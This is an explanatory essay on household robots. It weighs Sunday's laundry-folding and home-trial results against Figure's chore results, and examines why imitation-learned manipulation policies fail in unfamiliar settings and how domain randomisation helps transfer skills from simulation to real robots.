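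No robot did any chores in this experiment. A model can get slightly better at predicting a robot's next movement while the robot still drops the same towel, because the errors that make it fail may be rare and hardly affect the average. As 腾讯科技 points out, the experiment also kept the model size fixed, so it doesn't show what a larger model would gain. The one successful forecast covered a single doubling, which gives some reason to expect the next doubling to follow the same curve, but much less reason to expect the tenth to.

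### Sunday's laundry test

Sunday chose a narrower job. Its robot, Memo, has two arms on a wheeled base, and its first household skill is folding clothes. Several start-ups have made the same choice, and 凤凰网科技's *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (2026) gives their reasons, drawing on Business Insider. Folding demonstrates real skill because cloth creases and hides parts of itself, which makes it hard to handle. Yet a dropped shirt rarely breaks, as the roboticist Ayanna Howard notes. People can also bring the laundry to the robot, so it hardly has to move around the house. Folding therefore avoids much of the variation and danger of a home.

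Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (July 2026) reported that the company's robot, Memo, had folded 778 garments in 785 autonomous attempts. The company had collected no data in the test homes and used one version of the policy throughout. An attempt succeeded if the robot folded the garment and added it to the stack without human control.

| Garment | Attempts | Folded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts | 312 | 309 | 99.0% |
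| Shorts | 98 | 98 | 100% |
| Thick long-sleeved tops | 85 | 85 | 100% |
| Trousers | 85 | 84 | 98.8% |
| Thin long-sleeved tops | 79 | 79 | 100% |
| Leggings | 54 | 52 | 96.3% |
| Polo shirts | 46 | 46 | 100% |
| Blouses | 19 | 18 | 94.7% |
| Sleeveless tops | 7 | 7 | 100% |
| All | 785 | 778 | 99.1% |

Success rates differ little between garments, and the differences are based on only seven failures in total. Blouses have the lowest rate, with one failure in 19 attempts. T-shirts account for two-fifths of all attempts, so they affect the overall rate most. A family with many blouses and few T-shirts might see a slightly lower rate, but 19 attempts are too few to tell.

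Sunday left out socks, underwear, bras and accessories, reasoning that people pair, sort or hang these instead of folding them. That is a reasonable definition of folding, but 99.1% is therefore not the share of a normal laundry basket that the robot can handle. Towels were not on the declared list either, though Sunday published a video of Memo folding one.

Within those limits, garments ranged from XXS to 8XL and lay crumpled in piles or baskets. The robot worked from either side of the bed or from its foot, on sheets of different colours. The rate varied little across these conditions. It was 98.8% for piles on the bed and 99.5% for baskets on the floor, and the lowest rate for any sheet colour was 98.0%, on dark sheets. Sunday also made videos in which people knocked clothes to the ground, closed blackout curtains or let a child play next to the robot, according to humanoid.guide. These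 show that the robot can recover from such disturbances, but not how often it does.

The grading was fairly careful. Sunday set the scoring rules before the test. One trained annotator scored each attempt from video, another reviewed the score, and a lead settled disagreements. Successful folds also received up to five stars, losing one for each kind of flaw, such as edges more than two inches out of line. About 74% of successful folds earned five stars, and 98% earned at least four. A three-star fold still counted as a success, so a stricter standard might give a slightly lower success rate.

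Speed is a clearer weakness. The robot took an average of 2 minutes 19 seconds per garment, including its own retries. A load of 20 would therefore take about 46 minutes, though that may not matter to someone who can leave the room.

How well the test measures performance in unfamiliar homes also depends on how many homes it included and how the attempts were spread among them. Sunday breaks its results down by garment, starting position, robot position and sheet colour, but not by home. A hundred folds on one bed are much weaker evidence of generalisation than one fold on each of a hundred beds, even at the same success rate.

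Tony Zhao, Sunday's co-founder and chief executive, says in IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026) that outsiders rarely know how many attempts lie behind a robot video or under what conditions the robot worked, so they cannot compare companies. Sunday proposes that developers report together the performance, the range of conditions it covers, and the extra data or help needed at each new site. It calls a result that meets this standard a "Solve". The idea is sound, though a Solve would be more convincing if someone outside the company checked the result.

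### Twenty households

In autumn 2026 Sunday put its Memo robots into 20 homes chosen from its waiting list. It had planned to select 50 households (SiliconANGLE, 2025) and is still recruiting. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) describes in detail the results, which appeared on 4 December. Over several weeks the robots carried out 121 folding missions, about six per home, and handled 1,860 garments, about 15 per mission. Sunday calls this the largest deployment of robot manipulation in homes so far.

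This evidence differs from the July test because residents decided when to use the robot and what to give it. Memo started folding within 20 minutes of arriving. Residents could use an app to choose how it sorted more than 20 types of clothing into four piles, and the policy took these preferences as input without further training. They started 77% of missions by voice at the beginning and 91% a week later. Some had trouble guessing what the robot would do next, so Sunday added a live display of its current task to the app.

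The headline result, that the robots worked without teleoperation for 99.8% of task time, measures autonomy rather than success. If a robot spends three minutes folding a shirt badly and nobody intervenes, all three minutes count as autonomous. The number of garments "handled" doesn't measure how many were folded properly either.

At the average speed from July, 1,860 garments would take about 72 hours, so the remaining 0.2% would be nearly nine minutes. Human help lasted less than three minutes at a time on average, so by this rough estimate the robot needed help at least three times, and perhaps many more if most interventions were brief. Even ten would be few for 121 missions. That is a strong result for a robot in other people's bedrooms, if the folds were about as good as in July.

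Before sending the robots into homes, Sunday spent more than 4,400 hours evaluating them on over 2,000 garments and tested each finished robot's hardware for 50 hours. None broke down during the trial. Sunday also updated the software about once a week, so if any update changed the policy, the 99.8% comes from a system that was still improving during the count. Households that join a waiting list for a robot may also be more patient, or have more space, than most.

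Other companies have started with cleaning, which involves many more objects and surfaces than laundry. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) describes a San Francisco company betting that humanoids can provide a home-cleaning service. Experts in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* expect wider adoption of household humanoids to take years.

### The dispute over Helix 2.5

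Tony Zhao responded to Figure's results in 30 homes by saying that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability, and pointed out that the robot had failed nearly half the time. A home may contain fragile objects, small children and pets, so its owner has to be able to trust the robot unsupervised. Zhao knows the subject well, having helped to create ALOHA and ACT, two influential imitation-learning systems, but as the head of Sunday also competes directly with Figure. In an earlier exchange, Zhao asked why a Helix 02 demonstration used only plastic tableware, and Adcock answered with a video of the robot handling glass, according to 极客公园.

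Zhao's objection holds regardless of the motive. A robot that fails to make the bed one time in three needs someone to check its work, and that person could often have made the bed in the same time. Figure's counts are less informative about safety because the 183 failures include missed toys, overrun time limits and safety stops, and one safety stop would matter more to a family with a toddler than a dozen toys left on the carpet.

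The contrast with Sunday's own 99.1% is much less convincing. Sunday scored each garment separately, whereas Figure's robot had to fold four towels in a row and put them all in the basket. It also had to make beds and search a room for toys. Neither robot has attempted the other's test, so we can't tell from these results which company's robot is more reliable.

Nikolai Ensslen makes a broader criticism, arguing that Figure's success rates prove imitation learning does not generalise, though Ensslen credits the company for publishing them. By Ensslen's definition, a skill generalises only if it works every time in a new place. Ensslen co-founded Synapticon, which makes motion-control systems for robots, and now develops humanoid systems, so this view is not neutral either.

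The conclusion follows from that definition, but few human skills would meet it. More usually, a policy is said to generalise poorly if it does much worse in new conditions than in familiar ones. The 56% can't show this by itself, because it covers only unfamiliar homes. If the same policies also finished 56% of their chores in the places where they had trained, the difficulty would be the chores, not the change of home. The comparison with Helix 02 suggests this, since a policy trained on data from its own test site did about equally well. But the comparison is only a rough guide, because the two models differ in their pretraining and in the amount of chore data.

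Sunday tested its policy in the environments used for its final training and in new ones. Without pretraining, the policy succeeded in 96% of attempts in the familiar environments and 14% in the new ones. With about an eighth of the pretraining data, the rates were 100% and 90%, and with all of it, both were 100%. Each rate comes from only 50 attempts, so the last result does not mean that the policy never fails. But the gap shrank from 82 percentage points to roughly zero with pretraining, which is strong evidence that learning from human examples can generalise.

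Ensslen could reply that ACT-2 does more than imitate. It begins with recordings of people doing chores in sensor-equipped gloves, but according to IT之家, the robots then practise by themselves on Sunday's test platform and learn from their mistakes. In its July article, Sunday defers most details of this later training to another publication. The result therefore shows that a system built largely on human examples can fold clothes in new homes, but it is unclear how much the robots' own practice contributed.

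A broader argument about generalisation underlies Ensslen's criticism. 极客公园 reports that GPT-6 has changed what some robotics engineers expect. On a task it has not trained on, the model can work out the goal from context, make an attempt and correct itself based on the result. A conventional vision-language-action model has learned which movements go with which images, and may keep repeating a movement that isn't working. Helix 2.5 does step back and try again in Figure's videos, but the videos don't show whether it can identify why an attempt failed or has only learned to copy people who do the same.

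Figure tells its critics that the success rate will rise with more data. The company has committed an initial $3.5 billion to computing power, with installation starting in the second half of 2027. Koetsier already wonders whether the robot could reach 95% within months. If Figure is right, the 44% failure rate is mostly due to insufficient scale, and the same method will gradually eliminate it.

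Figure's evidence supports part of this claim. In the control experiment, Index pretraining raised the rate from 8% to 56%, and in the scaling experiment, prediction error was still falling at the largest amount of data. But Figure lacks a measured link between prediction error and finished chores. Sunday, a competitor, has published one that partly supports Figure's claim. In Sunday's tests, more pretraining data both reduced prediction error and raised folding success.

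The same tests also show why nobody can use Figure's curve to predict a future success rate. Sunday trained one model on a quarter of its data, selected for quality, and another on an unselected half. Both had a prediction error of 0.0682, but the robot succeeded 87.9% of the time with the first model and only 64.1% with the second. Figure could keep lowering its prediction error and improve its success rate a lot or rather little, depending on what the added recordings contain.

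Figure could test its claim without waiting for the new computers. It already has four models trained on one, two, four and eight times as much data, all fine-tuned for its chores. Running them in the same 30 homes would show whether the robots finish more chores as the prediction error falls.

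## Why does a skill that works in one place fail in another?

Figure's robot failed to make the bed in 46 of 140 trials, but the count doesn't show what went wrong. In a hypothetical case, a humanoid has learned to make beds from demonstrations in which every mattress was 50 cm high, but the mattress in a new bedroom is 60 cm high. The robot's camera is 160 cm above the floor, its shoulder is at 130 cm, and the nearest corner of the duvet is 80 cm in front of the robot.

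Because the bed is higher, the corner appears further up in the camera image, where a more distant corner would appear on a bed of the usual height. A policy that judges distance only by position in the image will send the hand towards a point 88 cm away and 10 cm below the real surface. The hand runs into the duvet at 77 cm, 3 cm short of the corner. The fingers close on a shallow fold of cloth, and when the robot pulls, the fold slips out and the duvet slides sideways. The people who gave the demonstrations never lost their grip, so no recording shows what to do next, and the robot may start smoothing the duvet without having pulled it up.

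Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested almost exactly this change in simulation in *LIBERO-RIG*. They raised or lowered the table under a robot arm but kept the same tasks, which came from LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop jobs such as putting a bowl on a plate. The table below averages their results for two groups of ten tasks, and each figure is based on 1,000 attempts. π0.5 is Physical Intelligence's general-purpose model, and the other two are openly available vision-language-action models.

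| Table raised or lowered by | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 98.0% | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| 1 cm | 97.2% | 97.5% | 95.8% |
| 2 cm | 98.1% | 95.9% | 90.5% |
| 4 cm | 96.9% | 91.4% | 64.0% |
| 7 cm | 90.0% | 69.3% | 22.6% |
| 10 cm | 78.7% | 47.6% | 4.6% |

When the table's height changed by 10 cm, π0.5 still succeeded nearly four times in five, but X-VLA almost always failed, even though it had done just as well as π0.5 at the usual height. X-VLA outputs the hand's destination as a fixed position in space, so it may have learned the table's usual height along with the task. The objects were all rigid, and soft ones such as a duvet might be harder to handle.

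### How small errors compound

A robot that copies a person can drift away from the situations in its recordings, and a theorem by Ross and Bagnell limits how much this can cost. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it as follows. A task takes T decisions, and each costs between 0 and 1. In the situations the expert visits, the policy picks a different action from the expert with probability ε. Then

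J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε,

where J(π) is the policy's expected total cost and J(π*) is the expert's.

The bound grows with the square of the task's length because it allows for every decision after the first mistake to be wrong. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), the first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, where ε is the chance of a mistake at each step, and that step and all later ones, T − t + 1 in total, count as wrong. With ε = 0.001, a policy would get about 4.9 steps wrong on average in a 100-step task and about 18.8 in a 200-step task, nearly four times as many. A policy that recovered immediately after each mistake would average only 0.1 and 0.2 wrong steps.

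Quadratic growth is the worst case, and some problems do show it, but the theorem doesn't establish that making a bed is one of them. The theorem also assumes that the robot works in the same conditions as the expert. In a new home the policy will probably make more mistakes from the start, so the higher bed both causes the first error and leaves the robot in a situation it can't recover from.

The theorem fits robots imperfectly because it counts each action as either matching the expert's or not. A robot arm never repeats a movement exactly, so by that measure it would be wrong at every step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) measures the size of the deviation instead and reaches a worse result. If a smooth policy without randomness learns only from an expert's recordings, its error can grow exponentially with the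 length of the task. This can happen even in a system where disturbances die away by themselves.

Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways around the problem. In a simulated system they designed to be difficult, ordinary behavioural cloning drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise, did better, and outputting four or eight actions at a time helped further. This gives some theoretical support for action chunking.

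However, chunking can delay a robot's response to changes. If the duvet slips at the start of a chunk, the robot keeps pulling with an empty hand until the chunk ends. Cui and colleagues slowed a simulated robot's control loop to a quarter of its usual rate, so that each eight-action chunk lasted 1.6 seconds. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to 10% of its normal level. When the model took in new images every 0.4 seconds instead, its success rate was 80% of normal.

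### What corrections add

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). Engineers first train a policy on demonstrations and let it attempt the task. An expert then labels the situations the policy got into with the right action, such as letting go of the fold and finding the corner again. The engineers add these examples to the data, retrain the policy and repeat the process.

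After enough rounds, the expected cost of the best policy is at most J(π*) + uTε, plus a constant, where ε is the error rate on the situations collected during those rounds and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When u is small, the cost grows in proportion to the length of the task, T, instead of its square. A slipped duvet has a small u because an expert can pick it up again in seconds. A smashed wine glass may spoil the rest of the task, which makes u about as large as T, so the cost can again grow with the square of T. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth in the worst case, even with an expert available to answer questions.

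Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a handwriting task. It is harder to use on a real robot, because a person can't easily name the right movement for every camera image. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) uses a variant called HG-DAgger, in which a person takes control when the robot goes wrong. Ultra's remote staff do much the same for its packing robots. But corrections made beside a 50 cm bed may not help when the bed is 60 cm.

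### Why a few centimetres matter

A robot that crosses the bedroom 5 cm to the left of its planned path usually still arrives. A robot 50 cm wide has 15 cm to spare on each side of an 80 cm doorway, and it can correct its course as new images come in. A gripper has much less room. The one in LIBERO-RIG opens to 79 mm, so a mug 70 mm wide leaves less than 5 mm on each side. A missed grasp can also tip the mug over, whereas driving slightly off course doesn't move anything in the room.

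Cui and colleagues measured this by adding random errors to the simulated controller's estimate of the hand's position, so that the arm moved to the wrong place. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 98% of the time with typical errors of 5 mm, 89% with 1 cm and 47% with 2 cm. When only the policy received the false positions and the arm moved accurately, success stayed at 96% even with 2 cm errors. The policy evidently located the hand by camera, but good vision couldn't make up for inaccurate movement. They made only 100 attempts at each error size, but the drop at 2 cm is far too large to be chance.

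Small driving errors matter once the robot stops and reaches for something. Moving the simulated robot's base by 5 cm and turning it by 10 degrees cut the average success rate of eight models from 93% to 69%. A household robot could therefore cross the room without trouble but stop 5 cm from the best spot and fail to grasp the duvet.

### Camera position and appearance

Researchers change one thing at a time to find out which changes hurt a robot's performance most. In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested how well a real robot, trained on more than 115,000 demonstrations, picked up objects such as a Pepsi can. They shone coloured lights on the scene, covered surfaces with patterned paper, added unfamiliar objects or turned the robot's head.

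| What changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.7% |
| Background | 88.9% |
| Lighting | 83.3% |
| Other objects nearby | 80.6% |
| Pattern on the table | 52.8% |
| Camera angle | 45.8% |

Each figure for a changed scene comes from only 24 or 36 attempts, so the order of neighbouring rows is uncertain. The large drops are clear, though, and the training data helps to explain them. During the demonstrations, the robot's head had always pointed the same way, while the backgrounds had varied a lot. In a simulator, without that extra variety in backgrounds, Xie and colleagues found new backgrounds harder than new lighting or extra objects. How hard a change is for a robot therefore depends largely on whether the thing being changed varied in training.

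*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran a larger simulated version with ten newer models and seven kinds of change. The table shows four of the models, including a version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera. π0 and π0-FAST are earlier relatives of π0.5.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% | 85.5% |
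| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 16.8% | 15.8% | 66.4% |
| Arm's starting position | 37.2% | 43.7% | 6.6% | 24.8% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 73.2% | 61.0% | 63.3% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 68.2% | 79.6% | 73.0% |
| Background | 92.4% | 92.5% | 78.5% | 67.7% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 51.4% | 79.4% | 75.8% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% | 70.3% |

Changes to the camera and the arm's starting position lowered scores the most. Starting the arm in an unusual position creates much the same problem as losing its grip, because few demonstrations pass through either position. The low scores in the starting-position row are therefore some evidence that these models recovered badly from their own mistakes.

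Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues call modest moved the camera by as much as 75 degrees around the scene or doubled its distance. In LIBERO-RIG, smaller movements also lowered success rates. Turning the camera by 10 degrees cut the average from 93% to 60%, and moving it 20 degrees around the workspace and somewhat nearer or further away cut it to 45%. Such movements shift everything in the picture. In *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the largest shifts moved the target object by 31 to 42 pixels in an image 256 pixels wide.

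Findings differ on which camera matters more. In LIBERO-RIG, moving the fixed camera usually hurt performance more than changing the wrist camera, whereas *RoboLab* (2026), another simulated benchmark, found that the wrist camera mattered more. The choice of models may partly explain the difference, because even in LIBERO-RIG, π0.5's performance fell more when its wrist camera was changed.

Studies disagree even more about lighting. In RoboLab, models succeeded 90–100% of the time under large lighting changes. But *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), which tests real robots inside a lit enclosure, reports that one policy's success at folding a towel fell from 60% to 7% when the enclosure's lamps were off. In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026), dimming the room around a cheap robot arm barely darkened the images because the cameras compensated. A lighting test may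 therefore measure the camera's automatic settings as much as the policy.

### Objects, contact and cloth

A robot has to change its reach when a mug is in a different place, and its grip when the mug has a smaller handle. Gao and colleagues also list properties that may not be visible in the image, such as mass, friction and fragility.

Changes in an object's position have caused the most trouble in simulated tests. Fei and colleagues found that several models coped well with extra objects on the table but did much worse when the target was in a new position. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) moved the target by increasing distances. OpenVLA and π0 failed every time the target was moved more than 0.2 simulator units, and π0.5 failed every time beyond about 0.4. The arm often reached for the object's old position. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm still closed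 its gripper where the bottle had been.

These results look far worse than the roughly 70% that π0 scored for changed layouts in LIBERO-Plus, partly because LIBERO-Plus combines moved targets with added objects, which are easier to handle. Both studies also used models trained on LIBERO, where each object stays in nearly the same place across the demonstrations, so a model can do well on the standard test by memorising that place. Sunday's robot couldn't have folded crumpled clothes from piles and baskets by memorising positions, so imitation doesn't always lead to such memorisation.

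Physical contact causes problems that better vision may not solve. Cui and colleagues enlarged the simulated gripper's rubber pads by up to a quarter, which narrowed its opening by just 2 mm. One task was to put a mug in a microwave. With the largest pads, the robot could still grasp the mug but usually dropped it on the way, and no model succeeded more than twice in 22 attempts.

Cloth is harder still. In Robohub's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University explains that lifting one corner of a T-shirt moves the rest, and that people feel the fabric slip and adjust their grip almost without thinking. A robot that relies on cameras may notice the slip only after it has lost hold of the cloth.

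### Unusual states and hidden faults

A nearly full dishwasher is a different kind of problem because the robot may recognise every plate and know where the rack is but have no example of the particular arrangement in front of it. A rack with only 12 slots can be filled in 4,096 ways, even if all the plates are identical. People giving demonstrations are likely to start with an empty rack, so crowded ones will be rare in the data. Crowded racks are also harder to load, since the robot may have to move a bowl before the last plate will fit. Amazon's stowing robot did much worse when it first had to push other goods aside, but its software could often choose an emptier bin, whereas a household usually has only one dishwasher.

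Other problems don't show up in the image. Cui and colleagues rotated the direction of every movement command to mimic bad calibration between the camera and arm. The first image was identical to the normal one, but a 10-degree error cut average success from 93% to 75%. No model was best at everything. X-VLA, which had done so badly in the table-height test, was almost unaffected by the rotation, because it outputs a destination instead of a small movement and can keep correcting towards the same point.

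### Instructions and appliance controls

In LIBERO-Plus, rewording the instruction reduced success less than moving the camera did, apparently because the model was largely ignoring the instruction. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT performed about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, with both on the table, success dropped nearly to zero because the robot tended to fetch its usual object. Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction with "xxx" and got almost the same movements.

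In LIBERO, a model can often infer the task from the scene, so training does little to make it use the instructions. That doesn't work in homes, where a robot in the same kitchen might need to load the dishwasher in the evening and empty it in the morning.

The same instruction can also require different actions on different appliances. "Start the dishwasher" may mean pressing a button on the front, turning a dial, or opening the door to reach a hidden panel and holding down a key for three seconds. A robot that has memorised the movement for one dishwasher will need to work out the controls of another. Zhou and colleagues found problems even with familiar controls. Their robot could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but it failed when told to do both in one instruction.

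### When everything changes at once

An unfamiliar home changes the camera's view, the furniture, the objects and the lighting all at once. Researchers still disagree about whether these changes make each other worse. Suppose a robot always succeeds in its usual setting, but only 80% of the time under new lighting and 60% of the time with a new camera angle. If the two effects were independent, it would succeed 48% of the time with both changes.

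Xie and colleagues would expect about 60%, the success rate under the harder change alone. In their simulator, 16 of 21 pairs of changes were about as hard as the harder change in the pair. Their real robot succeeded 50.0% of the time with a new table pattern and new objects, compared with 52.8% with the new pattern alone. Fei and colleagues would expect less than the 48% that independence predicts, because the pairs they tested consistently did worse than such predictions. They used a single model but ran 2,000 trials per test. They also varied the arm's starting position, while Xie and colleagues mostly changed what the camera recorded. Two changes that only confuse vision may overlap, whereas an awkward starting position adds a separate problem. If so, Fei and colleagues' lower estimate is probably the better guide to homes.

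### Too little variety, or a limit of imitation?

One explanation for all these failures is that robots have seen too few different beds, cameras and kitchens. If so, the gap between familiar and new places should shrink as training data becomes more varied, and it should be largest where a new place differs in something the data held constant. The other explanation is that robots trained by imitation learn which movements go with which scenes, but not why those movements work. If so, more demonstrations should improve performance on similar cases, but robots should keep failing at longer tasks, fuller racks and new combinations.

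The evidence on changes in appearance and position mostly supports the first explanation. When Xie and colleagues increased the number of simulated training environments from 5 to 100, the largest gap fell from about 40 percentage points to under 10. Fei and colleagues trained a model on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations and raised its success rate with new camera viewpoints from 55.6% to 92.8%. Sunday and Figure found large benefits from broad pretraining in real homes.

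But training on one kind of variation may not help a robot handle another. The same training by Fei and colleagues raised success with new starting positions only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Cui and colleagues later retested that model and found it beat the ordinary OpenVLA-OFT only when the fixed camera changed. On every other change, including changes to the wrist camera, the two models scored within 2 percentage points of each other. If every kind of variation needs its own data, collecting enough to cover all homes could be very expensive.

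Better training methods can make these failures less common. By October 2026, a model called ΔWAM succeeded in 96.2% of LIBERO-Plus trials with new starting positions, according to *ΔWAM* (2026). Its overall score was 87.8%, compared with 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT a year earlier. When ΔWAM learns from demonstrations, its training method gives more weight to errors that affect its actions. Trouble with new starting positions had looked fundamental in 2025 but had largely gone, although new viewpoints and large rearrangements of objects remained difficult.

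The best evidence for a deeper limit comes from *Inductive Generalization for Robotic Manipulation* by Macaluso, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They argue that tests with new lighting, clutter and objects mostly check whether a policy can handle cases that fall between ones it has already seen. Their own tests make a task harder step by step, beyond anything in the training data. For example, a policy trained on dishwasher racks with up to four plates might be tested with six, eight and ten. Leading vision-language-action models that could handle distracting objects failed these tests.

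Macaluso and colleagues conclude that more data and larger models address a different problem. The failures alone are not enough to support that conclusion. Current models might fail because they have had too few examples of how difficulty increases. To find out, researchers would need to add such examples and test the models on still harder versions. Even so, recordings of half-empty racks seem unlikely to teach a robot to rearrange a full one.

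The theory suggests that the choice of demonstrations matters as well as the number. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that simple imitation can avoid runaway errors if the expert's recordings are varied enough and include examples of bringing the system back under control. Another thousand flawless demonstrations on 50 cm beds would do little to help the robot that has just dropped the duvet. A smaller set with beds of different heights, including some in which the corner slips and the person picks it up again, would probably help much more.

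## How does domain randomisation carry a skill from simulation to a real robot?

A simulator can supply much of the variety that demonstrations lack. An engineer can make the simulated bed higher by changing one number, and the robot can lose its grip on the duvet thousands of times without anyone having to straighten the bed. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) write in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* that reinforcement learning often needs hundreds of thousands or millions of samples, which could take thousands of hours on a real robot. A simulator can run faster than real time and on many computers at once. It also stores the exact position of every object, so it can label images and score attempts automatically.

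The policy learns to succeed under the simulator's physics, including any inaccuracies in them. A movement that exploits one of those inaccuracies may earn a high reward in training but be impossible on a real robot.

### What makes up the reality gap

Two teams that moved skills onto real machines described the differences in detail. Tan, Zhang and colleagues taught a small four-legged robot to trot and gallop (*Sim-to-Real*, 2018). Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues taught a five-fingered robot hand at the AI company OpenAI to turn a block (*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, 2018). The table combines their lists with that of Tobin and colleagues.

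| Source of error | In a typical simulator | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Simple surfaces and lights | Rich textures, camera noise, cables on the floor |
| Contact | Rigid bodies | Soft fingertips that deform |
| Motors | Deliver the force the program asks for | Force levels off at high current, and gears have slack |
| Delays | Commands act at once and sensors report at once | Both take time |
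| Sensors | Exact readings | Noise, drift, and moments when a camera loses sight of a marker |

Delays matter because the policy acts on old information. If a robot is tilting to the left, the policy pushes it to the right, but the next reading may still show the old tilt. The policy then pushes again, overshoots, and has to correct in the other direction. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, policies that were stable in simulation often oscillated on the real robot and then failed.

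Contact can turn a small error into a large one, because what happens next depends on whether a foot or finger touches something or just misses it. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024), a review of walking robots, names motors as a dominant source of simulator error and contact as another important one. For robots that handle objects, contact might cause more error than motors, since their fingers are touching things for much of the task.

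Engineers can avoid part of the gap between simulation and reality by choosing which sensors the policy uses. OpenAI's robot hand had fingertip touch sensors that measured the pressure of a fluid, which also changes with temperature and the weather. That would have been hard to simulate, so Andrychowicz and colleagues left the touch readings out.

### Training in many simulators at once

Domain randomisation accepts that no single simulator will be right and trains the policy in many different ones. Let ξ stand for a simulator's settings, such as friction, mass and delay, and let ρ be the distribution from which the computer draws them at the start of each attempt. In the version given by Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, training looks for the policy π that maximises

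J(π) = E[R(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from ρ,

where R(π, ξ) is the total reward the policy can expect in a simulator with settings ξ. This has the same form as the success rate S(D), except that engineers now choose the distribution themselves. The hope is that the real world will behave like one more draw from it.

Suppose a two-fingered gripper has to lift a cup of mass m by pressing on each side with force F. Friction can support a weight of up to 2μF, where μ is the friction coefficient, so the grip holds if F is at least mg/(2μ). The simulator picks one of four cups at random, each with equal probability. The paper cups crumple if the force exceeds 4 newtons (N).

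| Cup | Mass | Friction | Least force that holds it | Most it can take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, dry | 0.2 kg | 0.6 | 1.6 N | 4 N |
| Paper, wet | 0.2 kg | 0.3 | 3.3 N | 4 N |
| Mug, dry | 0.4 kg | 0.6 | 3.3 N | No limit |
| Mug, wet | 0.4 kg | 0.3 | 6.5 N | No limit |

Suppose a real mug weighs 0.35 kg and has a friction coefficient of 0.4, so the robot must squeeze with 4.3 N to lift it. A policy trained in a single simulator, set to the average mass of 0.3 kg and the average friction coefficient of 0.45, would squeeze with about 3.3 N if the reward included a small penalty for force. It would drop the real mug, even though the simulator's mass was off by only 50 grams and its friction coefficient by 0.05.

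Training on all four cups is not enough if the policy always squeezes equally hard. The best constant force is between 3.3 and 4 N, which lifts three of the four cups but still drops the real mug. A better policy would start at 3.5 N and lift the cup slightly. If the cup slips, it must be the wet mug, so the policy can safely tighten to 7 N. This lifts all four simulated cups and the real mug, even though the real mug matches none of the four.

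To do this, the policy needs a memory. Once the slipping stops, a mug held at 7 N looks the same as one held at 3.5 N, so a policy that receives only the latest image might loosen its grip again. Peng and colleagues therefore used a recurrent neural network, which passes a list of numbers from each step to the next. The network learns to keep whatever information helps increase its reward, without being programmed to store the friction or the mass. It can ignore differences that don't affect its actions, such as those between the wet paper cup and the dry mug, which need the same force.

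An engineer could instead train a separate program to estimate friction and mass, and pass those estimates to the policy. Peng and colleagues note that someone must then decide beforehand which quantities matter, which is hard for a complicated robot.

### Pictures first, then physics

Tobin and colleagues applied the idea to vision alone. They trained a neural network to find the position of a simple shape, such as a cone or a cube, on a simulated table. Every surface in each training image had a random colour, gradient or chequered pattern, with no attempt at realism. They also varied the lights, the camera position and the number of other objects on the table.

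They then tested the networks on 480 webcam photographs of real objects. The average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. Accuracy fell sharply when the training images used fewer than 1,000 different patterns. On a cluttered real table, the average error was 1.8 cm if the training images had included other objects and 7.2 cm if they had not.

Using two of the most accurate networks, a real robot picked up the right object in 38 of 40 trials, some in heavy clutter. This showed that a network trained without any real images could guide a grasp. But the network only located the object, and ready-made planning software moved the arm. The height of the table was also fixed, so the problem was effectively two-dimensional.

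Peng and colleagues instead randomised the physics, for a robot arm that had to push a puck to a target on a table. They varied 95 settings, including the mass of each part of the arm, the puck's friction, the delay between actions and the sensor noise. The ranges were wide, with the simulated puck weighing between 0.1 and 0.4 kg and its friction coefficient varying from 0.1 to 5. Training took about eight hours on 100 processor cores.

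| Training | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised, with a recurrent memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Randomised, last eight steps as extra input | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Randomised, no memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Not randomised, no memory | 51% | 0% | 10 |

The last two rows are the fairest test of randomisation, because neither policy had a memory. It is less certain that a recurrent memory works better than a simple record of recent steps, because there were so few real trials.

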